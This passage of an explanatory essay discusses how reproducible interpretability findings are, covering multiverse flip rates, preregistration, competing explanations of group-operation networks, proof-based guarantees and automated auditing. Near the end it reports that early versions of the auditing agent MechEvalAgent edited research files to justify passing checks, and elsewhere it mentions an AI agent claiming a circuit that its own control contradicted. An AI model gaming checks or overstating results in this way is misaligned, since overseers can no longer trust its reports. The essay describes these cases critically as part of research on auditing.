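Mahale proposes that a company should be able to put an explanation in its official documentation only if the modal share is at least 80% for a tolerance of 20%, or at least 95% for a tolerance of 5%. The company would also have to list the specifications with a citation for each option, publish the rule that turns results into statements, and report the modal share, the flip rate and the discarded specifications.

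GPT-2 small failed at every tolerance, with a modal share of 41.1%. Mahale also tried coarser and finer statements, and versions written for a person affected by a decision. The highest modal share among these was 72.9%, for a version with only two possible answers.

This criterion is useful because a regulator can apply it without deciding which method is correct. But it is less strict than it sounds, because a modal share of 80% corresponds to a flip rate between 0.32 and 0.36, so a second analyst with different settings could still disagree with the first about a third of the time. As written, the protocol also allows a company to meet the threshold and then file a statement other than the most common one, although Mahale presumably did not intend this.

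### Who decides what is defensible

The flip rate depends on which specifications the analyst includes. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* counts an option as reasonable if it has firm theoretical and statistical support. Mahale counts an option as reasonable if a published implementation uses it. This test is easier to check but weaker, since an option can become common because people copy it. When Liu and colleagues asked scientists to explain their analytic decisions, 33% of the reasons they gave were based on earlier studies or standard practice, and 25% on methodology.

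Including weak options can make a solid result look fragile. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects, and that no multiverse is "correct". Suppose nine of ten sound specifications agree, which gives a flip rate of 0.2. If the analyst adds ten unsound ones, split evenly among five other conclusions, the flip rate rises to 0.78 and the modal share falls from 90% to 45%.

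Near-duplicate specifications have the opposite effect. In the earlier example with a split of 5, 3 and 2, an analyst could run each of the five agreeing specifications with four random seeds and the others with one. The split becomes 20, 3 and 2, and the modal share rises from 50% to 80%, enough to meet Mahale's loosest threshold without any new evidence. A company that wants to file a particular explanation has a reason to add near-duplicates, so it should not choose the specifications alone.

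A multiverse can also mix different questions. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing a circuit, while sufficiency, another of Mahale's metrics, measures how well the circuit works alone. Two analysts who use different metrics may disagree because they are asking different questions, as may two who choose different baselines for an attribution. Some of the drop from 0.732 to 0.594 may therefore come from separating questions that have different answers.

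Analysts can also exclude specifications after seeing how well they work. *Boba* (2020), a tool for multiverse analysis, lets users drop statistical models that fit the data poorly. For circuits, the equivalent would be dropping those that do not reproduce the model's behaviour. Mahale's smallest circuits, which had 10 edges, gave the right name about 51% of the time, roughly as often as guessing between two names would. Few analysts would publish such a circuit. Excluding these circuits would raise the modal share substantially, from 41% to 61%, but it would still fail the criterion.

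Excluding poor circuits is reasonable if the analyst sets the accuracy threshold before seeing which statements it would remove. Otherwise, the analyst could pick a threshold that leaves their preferred statement in the majority. The red-card project is a good model for this decision because its teams judged each method from a description that left out the result. In an AI study, people who do not work for the developer could rate the proposed specifications the same way.

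### Why agreement does not make a statement true

The random circuits in Mahale's study are the clearest example of how results can agree without being correct. Those with 1,000 edges or more produced the same statement every time, so their modal share was 100% and their flip rate was zero. They would meet the filing criterion at any tolerance, even though they contain no information about how the model chooses a name. A high modal share should therefore be compared with that of random circuits of the same size, which the filing protocol does not require.

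Specifications can also share a flaw. All of Mahale's specifications used the same library, so an error in its code could push every circuit towards the same layers. In the red-card project, every team had the same observational data, which could not separate referees' prejudice from differences in how players behave, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that referees are prejudiced. In the final survey, the analysts mostly agreed that there was a positive relationship with an unknown cause, and on average they slightly disagreed that referee bias was the likely cause.

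When analysts disagree, some or all of their explanations may still be right. The minority may have used the better method, or there may be several right answers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one task in a language model can have several structurally different circuits that are all faithful, sparse and complete. Two analysts who each found a different one of these circuits would both be right about what their circuit can do, and would be wrong only if they claimed it was the only one.

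## Producing an explanation that others can reproduce

The flip rate shows how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. For others to reproduce the conclusion, the analyst also has to write those choices down and make as many of them as possible before seeing the result. The six-step procedure below starts once the analyst has a claim to make, so it doesn't limit how they explore the model first.

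| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | No possible result would count against the claim |
| 2. Fix the data, settings and cut-offs in advance | The code does something different from the plan |
| 3. Replace reading with a written rule or blinded coders | Two people sort the same items differently |
| 4. Test on held-out inputs and null models | The score drops on new inputs, or a random model scores as well |
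| 5. Report intervals, discarded runs and failed cases | The report covers fewer runs than the analyst performed |
| 6. Have someone else rerun the analysis | They have to ask what to do, or they reach another conclusion |

The statement "this layer handles refusals" is too vague to test. Joshi and colleagues recommend specifying the estimand, which is statisticians' term for the exact quantity that would answer the question. For this layer, the estimand could be how well a probe predicts refusals from the activations, or how much changing those activations alters the refusal rate on a set of prompts. The analyst should then claim only what that quantity measures.

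A claim about how a model works needs stronger evidence than a claim about what it outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the model's intermediate steps. Matching outputs cannot confirm a claim about the steps, as the XOR networks showed.

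The analyst then preregisters the prompts, settings and cut-offs by depositing the plan somewhere that records the date. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the analyst picked a cut-off for good reasons or because of the result it gave. The plan can list several specifications for a multiverse analysis instead of one. The analyst may depart from the plan if they report the change and the reason.

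Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research against its own code. In 7 of 30 projects, the agent found that the code did not carry out the stated plan. One project reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms, but a rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Using the smaller sample lowered the reported correlation, so such a mismatch isn't always an attempt to make a finding look better.

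The analyst should replace impressions formed from reading examples with rules that a program can apply, like those Birardi and Paulo use to group features. If no rule captures the judgement, at least two coders can sort the items with a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives borderline examples. The coders should not know the hypothesis or which items are random controls. If they find patterns in the controls as often as in the real items, their judgements are not evidence for the claim. If their chance-corrected agreement is low, the categories are probably too vague, and the analyst should revise the codebook using practice items and test it again on new ones.

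The analyst should test the claim on inputs that were not used to form it, and repeat the test on a suitable null model. For a circuit, this is usually a random circuit of the same size. For a claim about what a model learned, it is a randomly initialised network. In one of the projects that Bai and colleagues examined, an AI agent claimed to have found a circuit for unanswerable questions. Removing this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, so the project's own control contradicted its conclusion.

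A single score does not show how uncertain it is or which attempts failed. Of the 30 projects, 24 did not adequately report the uncertainty of their main results. Conclusions that contradicted the numbers were also common. One report said its results strongly supported a circuit for indirect objects, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. Leaving out discarded runs can also mislead, because a reader who saw only Mahale's 7,561 usable circuits would not know that more than half of the specifications produced none.

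Finally, someone else should rerun the analysis from the written plan without having read the conclusion. Bai and colleagues withheld the report from the agent that replicated each project, so that it could not copy the findings. Many of the obstacles were mundane, such as a published repository that lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments and another that contained a notebook that would not open. If the second analyst has to ask how to do something, the plan is missing a decision, which should be added to the next version.

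### Working one claim through

Take the claim that head 2.6 in Pythia-160M "attends to the previous token". As it stands, nobody could refute it, because any head attends to the previous token sometimes. Before the test, the analyst could register the following decisions:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Texts | 150 random texts from a named collection, none of them used during exploration |
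| Rule for each text | The head passes if, on average, the previous token gets more attention than any other position |
| Exclusions | The first token of each text, which has no previous token |
| Claim stands | The 95% interval for the share of passes lies entirely above 80% |
| Claim fails | The interval lies entirely below 80% |
| Undecided | The interval includes 80% |
| Comparison | The same rule for every other head in the model |

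Suppose the test gives the figure that Haklay and colleagues found for this head, 42% of 150 texts. The usual approximation for the interval is

0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 150) = 0.42 ± 0.08

which is about 34% to 50%. The unqualified name fails, and it would fail at any threshold above 50%. Someone who disliked this outcome could argue afterwards that 30% is enough, which is why the threshold belongs in the plan. Four times as many texts would halve the width of the interval, but they would not rescue the name unless the first sample was very unusual.

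The interval accounts only for random sampling within one collection of texts. The head may behave differently on other material, such as the indirect-object sentences on which experts first gave it the name. An analyst who suspects this can register a narrower claim about those sentences and test it on new ones. If the other heads passed the test on 5% of texts, head 2.6 would still be unusual by comparison, and the analyst could report that as a separate finding.

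The written record would then read "head 2.6 attended most to the previous token in 42% of 150 texts (95% interval 34% to 50%)", followed by the name of the text collection. This is harder to remember than "previous-token head", but another analyst can check it, and a reader knows how often to expect the behaviour.

### Two explanations of one network

Two teams can test carefully and still disagree, even about a tiny network. The best-documented dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one and then another always has the same result as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The network receives two permutations and has to identify the combined one, so it has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds two numbers,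 one for each input permutation, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Each permutation can be represented by a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then compares the product with each of the 120 possible answers by undoing that answer's rearrangement and adding up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix. In the simplest version, the total is the number of objects that end up where they started, so it reaches 5 only for the right answer.

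The evidence looked strong. The totals for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the same two sets accounted for nearly all of the weights that read the inputs and write the answer. Removing the parts regarded as noise in this account did not reduce the network's performance and often improved it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for permutations of five objects and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron checks a simpler fact about the result. One of their examples amounts to checking whether object 5 ends up in position 1. The neuron adds one number from each row of this table:

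| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first permutation puts object 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The second permutation moves the object here to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first permutation puts object 5 in position 4 and the second moves the object in position 4 to position 1, the numbers are 2 and −2, which sum to 0, and object 5 ends up in position 1. If the second permutation instead moves the object in position 2 to position 1, the sum is 4, which means another object ends up there. Permutations that share a number form a coset, which gives the account its name. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and position, the network can identify any permutation.

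A neuron's output of zero is ambiguous, because negative sums also become zero. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would improve if they replaced negative sums with their absolute values, so that only an exact match would give zero. The average loss (a measure of error) over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the signs of the numbers in both rows, since the same pairs still cancel, but fell to zero when they reversed only one row.

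The researchers found no stored matrices and no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. The outputs did match the diagonal totals, but the researchers showed that a network that counts shared cosets would produce the same match. Most of the evidence for the first account therefore also fitted the second. Chughtai and colleagues had tested their explanation's predictions, but those tests could not rule out an alternative with the same predictions. When an analyst writes down what would refute a claim, it helps to include at least one result that a rival explanation would predict differently.

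Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts correctly described individual neurons but left out how the neurons work together. In their explanation, the matrices act on a small set of vectors, or arrows, and each permutation only rearranges the arrows. For five objects, the smallest set has five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. A neuron's number for a permutation depends on where that permutation sends one arrow. Permutations that send it to the same place get the same number, as in the coset account, and the matrices determine where it goes, as in the first account.

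This explanation also shows why networks in the earlier results learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another that seemed equally suitable. Wu and colleagues found that a circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of arrows. The common set needs at least five arrows and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten arrows and 100 neurons. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) says this work unified the two earlier accounts, although Wu and colleagues call it only a step towards unification.

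### Comparing explanations by what they can prove

Wu and colleagues judged the explanations by how much of the network's accuracy each could guarantee. A guarantee is a mathematical proof that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. The test works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a minimum for the margin by which the idealised network's right answer beats every wrong one.
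3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the idealised network's margin is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer. If the real network could reduce the margin by 6, the proof guarantees nothing about that input, even though the real network may be right. A poor explanation gives an idealised network that differs greatly from the real one, so the proof guarantees little.

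A program could simply run the network on all 14,400 inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. The explanation is therefore useful only if it makes the proof faster. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared the methods:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the coset account | 0% | – |
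| Proof from Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks deviated from the explanation, for example because some pairs of arrows had no neuron. The 55 networks without such visible deviations had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The proof thus revealed gaps in the researchers' understanding that they would have missed with a score based only on the network's answers.

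The proof saves more time as the problem grows. Six objects have 720 permutations, six times as many as five objects. With a hidden layer of the same width, running every input takes about 6³ = 216 times as long, and the proof about 6² = 36 times as long. But most of the effort goes into first turning an informal explanation into an exact network and a valid proof. This was possible here because the task has a complete mathematical definition. Most behaviours of language models have neither a list of all inputs nor an agreed right answer for each.

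A guarantee of 0% also does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions wherever that account left details unspecified, and they acknowledge that some may have been stronger than necessary. Choosing those assumptions also took judgement, and the team that chose them had a competing explanation. It would be fairer to let each team write the proof for its own account. Wu and colleagues say that neither earlier account alone gave a useful guarantee, but their main experiment has a figure only for the coset account. The matrix-based account does not specify how the neurons multiply, so there is less to turn into a proof.

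Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing it is strong evidence against one. An analyst can find out how weak the supporting evidence is by running the same intervention on a model known to work differently.

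### Benchmarks, automated checks and guidelines

Most analysts cannot prove claims about their models, so they depend on more general tools. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. It has separate leaderboards for methods that find circuits and methods that locate a variable inside a model. An analyst can use the results to choose a method based on evidence rather than habit, although the rankings depend on the benchmark's tasks and scoring. For a new behaviour, the analyst must also choose the prompts, the contrasting input and the cut-off, and the leaderboards do not measure whether two people would reach the same conclusion.

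Bai and colleagues' agent, MechEvalAgent, checks finished research instead. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fills in a checklist on whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code runs and gives the reported numbers, and whether the findings carry over to another model or new data. The 30 projects were ten replications and ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten repositories by human researchers.

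MechEvalAgent's verdicts matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures the humans had found, and 51 they had not. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. The human judges took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by humans.

These figures are less impressive than they seem. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project, so nobody knows how often two humans would have agreed. The reported agreement is also not corrected for chance. MechEvalAgent passed roughly three quarters of the items. If the humans did too, chance alone would produce about 63% agreement, and the reported agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.5.

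Some of the 51 extra failures may also be differences in interpretation. Humans and MechEvalAgent agreed in only 30% to 40% of projects about whether code was redundant. The researchers ran each check three times and counted a failure if it appeared once, which raises the total. When they required at least two failures out of three, agreement with the humans rose to 89.4%.

MechEvalAgent is most useful for tedious checks that reviewers skip, such as running every notebook. It still needs supervision, since early versions sometimes edited the research files to justify a pass. A single successful example is enough for a project to pass the check on new models. Because the agent compares each project with that project's own plan, two projects with contradictory conclusions could both pass.

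Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines for audits. They list common pitfalls with a check for each. For activation patching, for example, an auditor would ask whether the analyst had tried several kinds of prompt and tracked how the results varied. Researchers would propose and revise the guidelines on a public platform, which would also collect replications, criticisms and negative results too small for a paper. The closest precedent is MIAME, a biology standard for the minimum information researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

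The proposal is sensible but untested, and Lan and colleagues themselves say that nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tried and refined it in practice. The organisers of a many-analyst study could test the proposal by giving the guidelines to half of the analysts, chosen at random, and checking whether that half had a lower flip rate.

### Objections

The most fundamental objection is that somebody has to choose the concepts the procedure begins with. Suppose an analyst claims that an attention head makes a model truthful. "Truthful" could mean getting facts right, admitting uncertainty or avoiding contradictions, and the head might affect one of these but not the others. Causal methods can measure the effect of one variable on another, but they do not determine how to define the variables. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they ask whether obesity shortens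 lives, since the answer may depend on how people would lose the weight. Using an algorithm to find the variables does not remove the problem, because the variables it finds depend on the algorithm and its training data.

An analyst's choice can be subjective and still be reproducible. The analyst can, for example, define "truthful" in ordinary language, have several people label a hundred examples by that definition, and publish the labels and disagreements along with the code. Critics can then point to the examples they would label differently. If a language model applies the definition to a larger set, people can check a sample of its labels in the same way.

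A reproducible definition may still miss a distinction that matters inside the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The analyst should therefore state which experimental tests the definition has passed, because another test could show that it combines two separate things.

Another objection applies to causal abstraction, the kind of test Méloux and colleagues used when they made matching changes to an algorithm and to the XOR network. Lan and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggesting that such tests can become too permissive to be informative. The tests rely on a map that translates between the network and the algorithm, and an arbitrarily complicated map can do the computation itself. For example, a map that reads A and B from a network's activations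 and then calculates "A or B" will find that step in any network that keeps track of its inputs.

Analysts can respond by allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, but this assumes something about how networks store information. They should choose the permitted maps in advance and apply the same maps to a random network. If the algorithm fits the random network as well as the trained one, the fit is not evidence of how the trained one works.

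Standards could also make an arbitrary choice permanent. If every journal required mean ablation, analysts would agree more often, but they would all miss whatever mean ablation hides. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and remain open to revision. Standardising what analysts report, rather than which settings they use, also helps. A rule that every paper must state its ablation method would leave more disagreement than a common setting would, but it excludes no method and lets readers see why two results differ.

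Some researchers worry that rules would stifle exploration, which mattered a great deal in the group-operation case. Stander and colleagues started by examining weights and activations, and they noticed the cosets only when they plotted the neurons' values before negative sums were set to zero, a step no plan would have included. However, they became confident in the idea only after testing it with interventions. Rigorous testing can also aid discovery, since Wu and colleagues found what they had misunderstood by trying and failing to prove a guarantee. Analysts don't need to preregister exploration as long as they label it as exploration and save some data for a later test.

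The last objection is that explanations need not be reproducible if they are useful. Joshi and colleagues describe a growing movement that judges interpretability work by measurable results, such as whether it helps to control a model, rather than whether it explains the model correctly. Some work has succeeded by this standard. For example, concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play.

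For some purposes, practical success is the better standard. An analyst who wants a detector for harmful requests can report its error rate on new requests without claiming to know what the detector responds to. But success may not carry over when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can be highly accurate even though steering the model along the same direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour, and that a circuit can work on the test prompts but be unreliable on others. Practical success is also not enough when a rejected loan applicant asks for the reason, because a bank's explanation might satisfy applicants and reduce complaints while being wrong about the model.
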